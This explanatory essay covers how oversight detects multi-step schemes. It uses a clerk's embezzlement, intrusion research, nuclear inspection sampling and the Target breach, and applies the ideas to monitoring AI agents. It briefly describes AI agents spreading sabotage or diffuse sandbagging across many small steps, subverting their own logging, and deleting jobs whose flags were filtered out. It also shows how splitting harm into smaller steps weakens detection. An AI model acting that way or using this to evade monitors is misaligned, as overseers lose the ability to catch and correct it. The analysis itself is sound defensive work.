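# Detecting single steps of a multi-step attack and reconstructing the whole: how the two differ and how oversight should measure them

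## What is a multi-step scheme, and what counts as catching it?

A multi-step scheme is a set of actions that together serve one hidden harmful aim. Embezzlement often takes this form, and so do most serious break-ins to computer networks. Each action is a step, and a step may be harmless by itself. The people and programs that watch for schemes can therefore succeed or fail in more than one way. For example, a program may flag one odd payment while nobody suspects a plan. An accountant may be sure that money is going missing but not know which entries account for the loss.

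In an invented example, a clerk in a firm's payments office steals from the firm in eight steps over one week. The clerk registers a new supplier, enters three invoices from it, releases three payments, and makes one ledger entry that books the cost to the maintenance budget. The supplier belongs to the clerk and has delivered nothing. The firm records 10,000 actions that week, so 9,992 are innocent, including most of the clerk's own work. A monitor (a person or program that reviews actions and scores them for suspicion) reads every record. It flags each of the eight guilty steps with probability 0.2 and each innocent action with probability 0.001. A flag on one record is an alert. The eight guilty records together are the scheme's footprint.

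### Four achievements

Suppose the monitor raises twelve alerts that week, which is close to its average. Two correctly flag steps in the theft, the second invoice and the third payment, and the other ten are false. The firm now has alerts on individual steps, but possibly nothing more. A reviewer who opens the invoice alert finds a registered supplier, a plausible amount and a matching payment, and closes the case. Although the alert was correct, nobody at the firm believes that a theft is under way.

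Scheme-level detection is the correct judgement that some scheme is under way, whether or not anyone knows its steps. It can happen without a single correct alert. Suppose the monitor misses all eight steps, but at the end of the week the maintenance budget is overspent and no one can find any maintenance that was done. The finance director rightly concludes that somebody is stealing but can't identify a single fraudulent record. A false alert can also lead to a correct conclusion. The monitor might flag an honest refund that the clerk made, and the reviewer, looking into the clerk, might hear enough from colleagues to call in the auditors.

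Real frauds often come to light through something other than a flagged transaction. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) analyses 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of them, account reconciliation (checking the books against another record, such as a bank statement) exposed 5%, and automated transaction monitoring exposed about 3%. The frauds that automated monitoring caught had run for a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips. A tip can name a particular invoice, so 43% is not the share of frauds that people suspected before they knew of any single step. The sample also includes only frauds that somebody caught.

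ACFE also found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Two of the signs on ACFE's list are a refusal to take vacations and unusual closeness to a vendor. Signs like these are grounds for suspecting a person, and they point to no record at all. (They are also easier to see once one knows who did it.)

Linking means recognising that two or more flagged steps belong to the same scheme. In the week of twelve alerts, someone would have to notice that the flagged invoice and the flagged payment concern the same supplier, and that the other ten alerts are unrelated. Twelve alerts make 66 possible pairs, and only one pair is right. Someone can detect a scheme without linking its steps. The finance director with the overspent budget, for example, could have both alerts and fail to connect them. Linking can also come before scheme-level detection, since two alerts on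 one unfamiliar supplier may be what makes a reviewer suspicious, so the four achievements have no fixed order.

Reconstruction is the most demanding standard. It means recovering the scheme's footprint, the order of its steps and its aim. A reviewer who has linked the invoice to the payment still lacks six records, including the supplier's registration, which is the record most likely to lead to the supplier's owner. Even with all eight records in the right order, the firm could still believe that an outside swindler had fooled an honest clerk. *A Systematic Survey on Multi-step Attack Detection* (Navarro, Deruyver and Parrend, 2018) makes the same point about computer intrusions, noting that an analyst who has identified the steps "can still miss the attack strategy".

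The differences matter because each achievement allows a different response. A firm that knows only that someone is robbing it can freeze all payments, but this also hurts its honest suppliers. Once it has linked two steps of the scheme, it can block one supplier. It needs something close to a reconstruction to recover the money, deal with the right person and be reasonably sure that nothing else is still running.

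### Why a step can look innocent

Payments clerks register suppliers and pay invoices all day. The clerk's eight actions amount to theft because of their purpose, which depends on who owns the supplier, and none of the eight records shows who that is. Even a very capable monitor has little evidence of theft if it judges each record only by its own contents.

Sometimes the harm is visible only when many steps are viewed together. A finance manager in Canada's public sector told the accountancy body ACCA about an employee whose individual transfers never triggered a review. Investigators saw the pattern only when they looked at many days together.

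The individual steps of a network intrusion can also seem innocuous, which Navarro and colleagues put first in their list of difficulties. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) notes that an analyst can identify some steps only by considering others. *DeepChronos* (Burkow, Agiollo and colleagues, 2026) gives the recent example of the 2024 intrusion at Change Healthcare, an American health-payments company. The attackers entered a remote-access portal with compromised credentials, moved through the network, copied out data, and released ransomware nine days after they got in. A login with a valid password is among the most ordinary events on a network. The order of events helps reveal an intrusion because some steps depend on others. Attackers must gain access to data before they can copy them out, so several weak signs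 in a plausible order are better evidence of an intrusion than the same signs in a random order.

In security research, Navarro and colleagues define a multi-step attack as all the steps that one or more attackers take towards a single specific objective inside a network, including at least two distinct kinds of action. Other researchers write of multi-stage attacks, attack scenarios or attack plans, and *A Review on Multi-step Attack Detection* (2025) adds "composite" attacks. Requiring distinct actions excludes a flood of identical requests that knocks a website offline, even one of millions of packets, but not a break-in that ends with such a flood. The clerk's theft would count, since registering a supplier and paying it are different acts, but the Canadian transfers would not, because each repeated the same act. That distinction seems fairly arbitrary for someone trying to catch the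 culprit, and the wider sense of "scheme", which covers both cases, is more useful for oversight.

The survey covers 181 publications and 119 detection methods, all meant to uncover an attack's structure and the links between its steps. Navarro and colleagues left out methods that infer an attack from its statistical effect on traffic without revealing that structure, which in the terms used above offer only scheme-level detection. The methods they kept link two actions on grounds such as a shared network address, closeness in time, or the fact that one action prepares the conditions for the other. In the clerk's case, the equivalent links are the same supplier, the same week, and a registration without which the firm could not have paid the invoices.

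Most defences do these jobs separately. Burkow and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as "detect first, correlate later", where one system raises alerts on single events and another then tries to assemble them into an attack. Their own system, DeepChronos, uses the history of earlier steps to help classify each new event. It still distinguishes a suspicious step from an attack, storing each suspected phase as evidence and raising an alarm only when several phases have accumulated in a consistent order.

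The same problem arises in overseeing AI agents, programs in which an AI model works through a task by itself, action after action. These tasks are getting longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time it takes a person. Its original measurements showed the length that leading models could manage doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since extended METR's tests to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Long tasks leave long records, which monitors now check. OpenAI's monitor reviews its coding agents' sessions after they end and passes suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).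 An agent with a harmful aim could spread its sabotage over many of those recorded actions. In a risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separately assesses targeted sabotage of safety research and "diffuse sandbagging" on that research, which means deliberate underperformance spread across the work. Diffuse sandbagging could extend over an enormous number of steps, none of which looks worse than ordinary mediocre work.

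### Five measures of a detector

To compare detectors one needs numbers, and five measures recur throughout the research. Averaged over many weeks like the clerk's, the monitor's results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's guilty steps | 1.6 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Innocent actions | 10 | 9,982 | 9,992 |
| All actions | 11.6 | 9,988.4 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of a scheme's items that the monitor flags, here 1.6 out of 8, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, 10 out of 9,992, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to a scheme, 1.6 out of 11.6, or about 14%, so a reviewer has to open roughly seven alerts to find one scheme item. People often confuse the last two measures. About six in seven alerts here are wrong, but someone who sees a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may assume that nearly all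 of them are correct.

The reason is the base rate, which is the share of guilty items among everything the monitor examines. In the clerk's week it is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, even though the base rate is a property of the firm rather than the monitor. Suppose the clerk steals in only one week of the year and the other 51 weeks are honest. Over the year the monitor raises about 520 false alerts and, on average, the same 1.6 correct ones. Precision drops from 14% to 0.3%, while recall and the false-alarm rate do not change. Landauer and colleagues cite studies in which up to 99% of alerts were false, enough to tire out the staff who check them and lead them into wrong decisions.

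In the clerk's case, each step leaves one record and draws at most one alert. In a real network, as Landauer and colleagues point out, a single step often sets off several alerts, and different steps can set off the same one. Ten correct alerts may therefore come from ten steps or only two, so anyone calculating recall has to decide whether to count alerts or steps.

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score instead of a plain yes or no. The usual summary of these scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The clerk's monitor has only two scores, flagged and unflagged. If we pick one guilty step and one innocent action at random, the probability that only the guilty step is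 flagged is 0.2 × 0.999, or about 0.20. The probability of a tie, with both flagged or both unflagged, is (0.2 × 0.001) + (0.8 × 0.999), or about 0.80, and half of that is 0.40. The AUROC is therefore about 0.60.

An AUROC of 0.60 looks low for a monitor that flags guilty steps 200 times as often as innocent actions. The score is low because most guilty steps get no flag, so they tie with nearly every innocent action, and the AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. The AUROC also ignores the base rate, so it stays at 0.60 over the whole year while precision falls sharply. A reviewer can't tell from the AUROC alone how many alerts will be worth opening.

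All five measures also depend on the unit being counted. So far the unit has been an action, but we could also count weeks and ask whether a scheme was under way in each one. One week in 52 contains a theft, so the base rate is about 2%. Suppose the firm treats any week with at least one alert as a week with a theft. Its recall on weeks will be much higher than 20%, because the monitor has eight chances to flag a step. But a week without a theft also produces ten alerts on average, so the same monitor would have a false-alarm rate of nearly 100% per week, compared with 0.1% per action.

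Recall can also describe what an investigator recovers after the alerts have come in. If an investigator starts from the two flagged records, opens the supplier's file and finds five more of the clerk's steps, they have recovered seven of the eight, a recall of 88% on the footprint. The monitor's own recall that week was 25%. Neither percentage measures whether the investigator put the steps in the right order or understood their purpose.

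## If each step is hard to notice, how likely is it that at least one is noticed?

The monitor misses any given step of the clerk's theft four times out of five, but it will usually flag at least one of the eight steps. If it flags each step with probability p, and missing one step doesn't change its chance of missing the others, then it misses all n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it flags at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the clerk's eight steps, that is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

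The chance of flagging every step is pⁿ, here 0.2⁸, or about 2.6 in a million. If the clerk repeated the theft every week, the monitor would flag all eight steps of a theft about once every 7,500 years on average. A monitor needs a p of only 0.083 for an even chance of flagging at least one of the eight steps, compared with 0.917 for an even chance of flagging them all.

The monitor flags an average of np = 1.6 steps per theft, and linking needs at least two. It flags no steps in 17% of thefts, exactly one in 34% (8 × 0.2 × 0.8⁷), and two or more in about 50%. When it flags only one, the firm gets a correct alert but has no other alert to link it to.

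### Misses that come together

The 83% holds only if the monitor's verdicts on the eight steps are independent, and a p of 0.2 doesn't guarantee that. A monitor with that p could give all eight steps the same verdict every time, in which case it would catch something in only 20% of thefts. Another monitor with the same p could flag one or two steps in every theft, and so catch something in 100% of them.

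Verdicts on the steps of one scheme are probably correlated, since the steps involve the same clerk and supplier, and the same monitor reads them all. If the monitor's developers trained it on forged invoices from outsiders, it may have learned little about employees who pay themselves.

Suppose that in 30% of cases the monitor can't detect that kind of scheme at all, so p is zero for every step. To keep the average at 0.2, p must be about 0.286 in the other 70%. In those cases the monitor catches at least one step 93% of the time, so it catches at least one step in about 65% of all cases. Adding steps raises this only slightly, and never above 70%, whereas the independent formula gives 99% for twenty steps.

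The other figures don't get worse. The average number of flagged steps is still 1.6, the chance of two or more is still about 50%, and the chance of flagging all eight rises to 31 in a million. The monitor raises as many correct alerts as before but concentrates them on fewer schemes. Its recall on steps is 20% either way, so a tester who measures only that won't find the blind spot. The correlation between its verdicts on any two steps is also easy to overlook, at only about 0.11. To find the blind spot, the tester has to count the schemes in which the monitor flagged no steps.

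In general, for the same average p, the monitor is less likely to catch at least one step if p varies from one scheme to another, and more likely if p varies among the steps of one scheme. For instance, if the monitor caught the supplier's registration 90% of the time and each of the other seven steps 10% of the time, p would still average 0.2, but the monitor would catch at least one step in 95% of thefts.

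### Why more monitors may not help

Adding a second monitor that is just as good as the first and has the same blind spot raises the chance of at least one hit from 65% to 70%, and adding more monitors with that blind spot cannot raise it further. If the second monitor's blind spot is equally large but unrelated, the chance rises to 88%. The second monitor adds the same number of false alarms in both cases.

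*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that people often argue redundancy without diversity is useless against systematic attack. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to methods for keeping AI systems safe. If all the methods failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one.

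Having different people build the monitors may not make the monitors fail independently. Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. The method's value depends on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The versions often contained similar errors, according to course notes in the University of Washington's *Probably not*, so extra versions may add some reliability, but less than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, also concluded that the assumption of independence was untenable, and they call it hard to measure how dependent the versions are. For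 life-critical software, this may be impossible. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such software needs.

AI models seem to have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Kohli then calculated the panel's effective number of independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even a huge panel with the same average correlation would be equivalent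 to only about 2.6.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested up to 32 judges and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on right-or-wrong errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 effective votes for ten judges that compared pairs of answers, with an average error correlation of 0.206.

Effective votes are useful for assessing majorities and averages, but a firm that investigates whenever any monitor objects needs to know how often all of them miss. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Still, a single judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the questions, so under an any-objection rule, extra judges greatly reduced misses, down to a floor of about 5%, but raised more false alarms. None of these experiments had judges look for sabotage,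 so the floor for real monitors could be quite different.

Using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that AI overseers may come to share blind spots just as people begin to rely on them more.

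Kim and colleagues also had models screen job applicants, with each model picking its top quarter for interview. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the models' agreement was not all error.

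A panel of judges can be made more diverse without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, who largely repeated one another. They replaced at most two members of each panel, removing judges ranked in the top six for accuracy and adding judges ranked 15th or lower. The panels' diversity, on a measure based on how the judges' answers differed from people's, rose by 25% to 56%, and their accuracy also rose slightly.

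### Many small steps or a few large ones

So far p has been 0.2 however many steps there were. But a scheme with a fixed total harm does less damage at each step if it has more steps, and smaller steps may be harder to notice. Everything then depends on how quickly p falls. The table gives the chance of at least one hit under three rules, assuming independence:

| Steps (n) | p stays at 0.2 | p = 0.8/n | p = 0.8/n² |
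|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 59% | 59% | 19% |
| 8 | 83% | 57% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 55% | 0.8% |

When p is 0.8/n, the expected number of flags stays at 0.8 however many steps the harm is divided into, and the chance of at least one flag levels off just above 55% (the exact limit is 1 − e^(−0.8)). When p is 0.8/n², the expected number of flags is 0.8/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chance of at least one flag can never exceed the expected number of flags, whether or not the steps are independent, so it also goes to zero.

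All three rules are plausible for some kind of check. Looking up whether a supplier has a real address works equally well for a small payment and a large one, so p stays roughly constant. If an auditor picks individual pounds at random from the accounts and examines the payments they belong to, halving a payment roughly halves the chance that the auditor examines it, which is close to the 0.8/n rule. A check for unusually large amounts can lose power much faster, because a small enough payment is no longer unusual.

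This is the main disagreement between people who expect long schemes to be caught and people who expect patient ones to escape. MITRE (2012), a non-profit that does research for the American government, takes the optimistic view of network intrusions, writing that defenders who understand the attacker's sequence of steps have "more opportunity to discover and respond to an attack". For extra steps to help the defender, p must fall more slowly than 1/n as the number of steps grows, and the misses must be largely independent. Pessimists assume that p falls faster than 1/n, or that the monitor can't detect that kind of scheme at all. The formula can't show who is right, so someone has to measure p for steps of different sizes.

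The answer probably depends on the scheme. The pessimists' assumption seems reasonable for diffuse sandbagging by an AI agent, since a single lapse can be almost arbitrarily small. But an intruder can't split a network login into smaller steps. Many schemes mix both kinds of step. The clerk's payments could be any size, but the firm can't make any of them until someone has registered the supplier. If the monitor flags that registration 20% of the time, the chance that it flags at least one step is at least 20%, however small the payments are. Defenders therefore have good reason to put their best checks on steps that are essential to a scheme and can't be divided.

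### Breaking one link

In a well-known computer security paper, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) go further and argue that the defender has the advantage. They describe an intrusion as a "kill chain" of seven stages: the intruder studies the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs a foothold, opens a channel for remote control, and only then acts on the objective. Since the intruder has to complete every stage, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". A defender who blocked each stage independently with probability 0.2 would stop 79% of intrusions.

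The claim holds only if every stage is necessary and the defender blocks a stage rather than just noticing it. In the clerk's case, refusing to register the supplier would prevent the whole theft, but stopping one payment would leave the other two. The formula for noticing a step doesn't cover blocking. For each stage, Hutchins and colleagues record whether the defence could stop the activity or only detect it.

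It also matters how early a step is noticed. Hutchins and colleagues point out that when analysts detect an intrusion at one stage, they can assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded. SANS, a security training organisation, makes the same point about detection that comes only after malicious code is running. Blocking the last step is enough if the intruder has not yet reached the objective, but it is too late if copied files have already left the network.

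Intruders can also try more than once. An intruder who gets through 21% of the time has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attempts are not independent, because defenders learn from each failed one. In their view, intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, so a defender who studies every attempt will recognise parts of the next. This advantage lasts only as long as defenders adapt faster than intruders do.

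Their main example comes from their employer, the defence company Lockheed Martin. In March 2009 its analysts found a malicious email, and the next day a second one from the same sender with much the same contents. A third email arrived on 23 March and exploited a software flaw that neither the defenders nor the software's maker knew about. The defenders blocked it anyway, because it came through the same network address as the second email. The program it would have installed was also identical to the earlier ones. The case shows that a defender can miss the newest part of an attack and still stop it by recognising an old part. But it is a single success that the defenders chose themselves, so we can't use it to estimate how often intruders changed enough to get past them.

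### How nuclear inspectors calculate it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has an official measure of the chance of catching at least one problem. Its inspectors check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. They can't measure every item perfectly, so they take random samples. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines detection probability for such a sample as the chance of selecting one or more defective items and correctly identifying at least one of them as defective. An item is defective if its contents differ significantly from the amount in the operator's records. Inspectors can fail by never selecting a defective item, or by measuring one and not noticing anything wrong.

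*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues) explains that the calculation starts from a fixed total loss, usually one "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The same loss could be a few items missing most of their contents or many items that are each slightly short. Inspectors calculate the detection probability across this range and report the lowest figure.

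An invented example from an ordinary warehouse shows why the range matters. The warehouse holds 100 crates of coffee, and two crates' worth of coffee is missing. An inspector weighs 20 crates at random on scales with a standard error of 5%, and counts a crate as short if it weighs at least 15% less than its label says. If two crates are completely empty, the inspector will certainly recognise one on weighing it but has only a 36% chance of picking one. If ten crates are each a fifth short, the detection probability is 87%, because the sample will probably include several and the scales usually reveal the shortage. If all 100 crates are 2% short, every crate in the sample is defective, but the scales are too crude to show it, and the probability is only about 8%. (Comparing the combined weight of the sample with the combined labels would work better here, though it would not show which crates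 were short.)

The probability of detection rises and then falls as the loss is spread more thinly, so the inspector can't find the worst case by checking only one end of the range. Bevill and colleagues therefore calculate the probability for many different numbers of defective items. The IAEA's glossary recommends dividing the sample among several measuring methods, suited to large, partial and very small shortages. In the example, weighing a few of the crates on much more accurate scales would raise the 8% probability of detection.

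The lowest figure is used because the other side chooses how to divide the loss, and Bevill and colleagues assume it will choose the division that gives the inspectors the least chance of detecting it. An average over all possible divisions would require knowing how likely each one is, and those probabilities could change as soon as someone learned how the inspectors worked. With the worst case, inspectors don't have to decide whether many small steps are easier or harder to catch than a few large ones. They can say that, under the calculation's assumptions, the probability of detecting a loss of this size is at least this high.

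Inspectors also sort items into groups with similar physical and chemical characteristics, called strata, and sample each group separately. If the detection probabilities for the amounts missing from each of S strata are DP₁, DP₂ and so on, the combined probability is

1 − (1 − DP₁)(1 − DP₂) … (1 − DP_S).

This is the same formula as for the clerk's eight steps, but with a different p for each stratum. For instance, probabilities of 30% and 20% combine to 44%. Because the total loss is fixed, more missing from one stratum means less missing from another, which changes the probabilities. The calculation therefore has to search the possible ways of dividing the loss among the strata for the lowest combined probability. This cannot be higher than the lowest probability for taking the whole amount from a single stratum, since that is one of the possible divisions. It can be lower, so good results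 for separate strata may make detection look more likely than it is.

Shared blind spots can undermine this calculation too. Bevill and colleagues' formula for a single stratum assumes that measurement errors are purely random. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes random errors from systematic errors, which stay the same over a series of measurements, so repeating the measurements doesn't reduce them. Scales that always read 3% too heavy would hide part of the shortage in every crate.

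The IAEA does not require certainty, and its common verification levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. According to the glossary, the probability achieved can be lower, because an inspector may pick a defective item and fail to recognise it. Even a modest probability of detection has some value as a deterrent, and deterrence is one of the stated purposes of the inspections. Finding one defective item is a sensible target because the IAEA's procedures then provide for a further sampling plan to follow it up.

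## Why can a scheme succeed after one of its steps has raised an alarm?

The clerk's firm can't follow up every alert as thoroughly as the IAEA follows up a defective item, because nearly all its alerts are false. About 14% are correct in the week of the theft, but the reviewer doesn't know which week that is. If someone steals in only one week in a hundred, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alerts and 1.6 correct ones over the hundred weeks, so each alert has about a 0.16% chance of being correct.

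Bayes' theorem gives the same answer using odds. The hundred weeks contain a million actions, of which eight are guilty, so the odds that a randomly chosen action is guilty are about 8 to a million. The monitor is 200 times as likely to flag a guilty step as an innocent action (0.2 against 0.001), so an alert multiplies those odds by 200, giving 1,600 to a million, or about 0.16%.

A reviewer who closes every alert will be right more than 99.8% of the time, and closing them may be the sensible decision. Suppose a theft costs the firm £30,000, and a thorough investigation costs £200 and would recover all the money. Because only 0.16% of alerts are correct, investigating one recovers £48 on average, which is less than the investigation costs. The same is true of each of the thousand alerts, including the correct ones, so a firm that reasons this way will never investigate the clerk.

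### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the detected event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this idea to computer security and argued, contrary to earlier belief, that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

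A fuller version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers that produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 is an intrusion record. If a detector flagged every intrusion record and had a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 100,000, just two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged only 70% of the intrusion records, that figure would drop only to 58%. But if its false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, like that of the clerk's monitor, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, even with perfect recall.

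Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, while the best of those that looked for known attacks nearly met the requirement. Axelsson acknowledged that the assumed number of intrusions was a guess, and no experiments had measured how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Based on research on the operators of power stations and factories, Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

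Large organisations now employ analysts in security operations centres to review their alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications and concludes that the base rate is still a main cause of alert fatigue. It cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. An analyst there who handled 100 alerts a day would see one linked to an attack about once every 100 working days.

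Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts under this load write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skim the queue by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. These habits save time, but they probably do the most harm when a scheme's steps look minor, as the clerk's do. The survey also defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Testing the detector alone would not measure this rate.

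The evidence on alert fatigue is limited. Figures on the volume of alerts come largely from industry reports, and the 0.01% figure comes from a single site. The evidence that a stream of false alarms worsens analysts' judgement is mainly what analysts have told researchers.

### Reading alerts together

A reviewer can do much better by looking for people with several alerts. Suppose the firm has 100 employees who each record 100 actions a week and are equally likely to be the thief. The chance that a particular employee is stealing in a particular week is then 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999.

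An honest employee gets two or more alerts in a week with probability 0.46%. The thief, with eight guilty steps and 92 innocent actions, gets two or more with probability 53%. Two or more alerts are therefore about 114 times as likely for the thief, and the new odds are

(1 / 9,999) × (0.527 / 0.00464) ≈ 0.0114,

which is a probability of about 1.1%. For an employee with exactly one alert, the same calculation gives 0.035%. The second alert makes guilt roughly thirty times as likely, and it also changes what the firm should do. An investigation now saves £337 on average, more than the £200 it costs. Over the hundred weeks the firm would investigate about 47 employees instead of 1,000 alerts, and would have a 53% chance of investigating the thief in the week of the theft.

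Grouping the alerts by supplier works better still. Suppose the firm has 1,250 suppliers and records eight actions a week for each one. All eight of the clerk's steps concern the same fake supplier, which gets two or more alerts about half the time, whereas an honest supplier does so only 28 times in a million. A supplier with two or more alerts therefore has about a 12% chance of being the fake one. The alerts themselves are no better than before, but fewer innocent actions share a supplier than share an employee, so coincidences are rarer. The firm doesn't know in advance which grouping will expose a scheme, and every extra grouping it tries produces some coincidences of its own. (How investigators choose the links is a question for a later section.)

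These figures also hold only if false alerts fall at random, but they probably cluster on people with unusual jobs. If one honest employee handles refunds and triggers false alerts at ten times the normal rate, that person will get two or more in about 26 of the hundred weeks. All the other honest employees combined will do so about 46 times over the same period.

Waiting for a second alert also takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal costs too much but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. But a scheme continues while the defender waits. In the week of twelve alerts, the second correct alert was on the clerk's third and last payment, after the other two had gone out.

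### The Target breach

Target, a large American retailer, had several alerts on one server in 2013, and its security team acted on none of them. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) bases its account on press reports and expert analyses.

Intruders entered Target's network on 12 November. Around 28 November the company's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the intruders installed programs for sending stolen data out of the network, and a second product, made by FireEye, raised urgent alerts about the same server. It raised more when the intruders updated the programs on 2 and 3 December. The security team did not react, and had not allowed the FireEye software to delete malicious programs automatically. Data left the network for about two weeks, starting on 2 December. Target's managers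 testified that they knew nothing of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December. The thieves had taken details of some 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

If the team had responded to the first FireEye alerts within two days, it could have prevented most or all of this loss. Senate Commerce Committee staff point out that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and that the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. They do not say how many other alerts the team received in those weeks. The right alert is easy to pick out afterwards, but without that number we can't tell whether a typical alert deserved attention.

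The failure to connect the alerts is harder to excuse. Two different products had flagged the same server within about two days, which should have considerably raised the odds of a real intrusion, unless the same harmless activity often set off both. The FireEye software had also identified the outside servers that were to receive the data, so the team had specific servers to block.

### From record to response

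At Target the detectors worked and the response failed, but an alert can be lost much earlier. Before a harmful action can be stopped, a system must record it, a monitor must flag the record, and any further filters must keep the flag. A person must then read and escalate it, and someone must act before the harm is done. The table follows an invented case in which an AI agent does something harmful during one work session.

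| Stage | Chance of passing this stage after passing the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The system records the session for the monitor | 95% | 95% |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 86% |
| Later filters keep the flag | 80% | 68% |
| A person reads it | 90% | 62% |
| The reader escalates it | 70% | 43% |
| The company acts in time | 80% | 34% |

Every stage has a pass rate of at least 70%, but the company stops the harm only about a third of the time. Raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 99% would increase that to 38%, while raising the escalation rate from 70% to 90% would increase it to 44%.

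The percentages can be multiplied even if the stages aren't independent, because each one counts only the sessions that passed the earlier stages. But a company may test its monitor on one set of sessions and its reviewers on another, and then it can't safely multiply the results. For example, if the reviewers' test cases were all blatant, their pass rate will be too high for the subtler sessions that the monitor sends them.

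Each step gives a defender another chance to stop the scheme, but failures after an alert reduce every one of those chances. The clerk's monitor has an 83% chance of flagging at least one of the eight steps. If only one correct alert in ten leads anyone to act in time, the 20% chance of flagging each step becomes a 2% chance of acting on it, and the chance of acting on at least one step is 15%. That figure assumes that the failures are independent. If the firm doesn't record the clerk's actions, or the reviewer trusts the clerk and closes every alert, the defender loses all eight chances.

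Anthropic has described losses at two of these stages. A security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use the company did not log. Staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check. Where records do exist, they must also be trustworthy. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that developers should treat the systems that record agents' actions as critical to security, because monitoring doesn't help against an agent that can subvert it.

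An alarm can also be filtered out before it reaches a person. In a report from April 2026, Anthropic describes two incidents in which its model Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted many computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither flag got through a later set of filters that discards 95% of the monitor's flags. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filters focus on higher-risk kinds of behaviour. Such filters are hard to avoid when the monitor flags about 1% of internal traffic and researchers read around 50 agent sessions a week.

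### What AI companies publish

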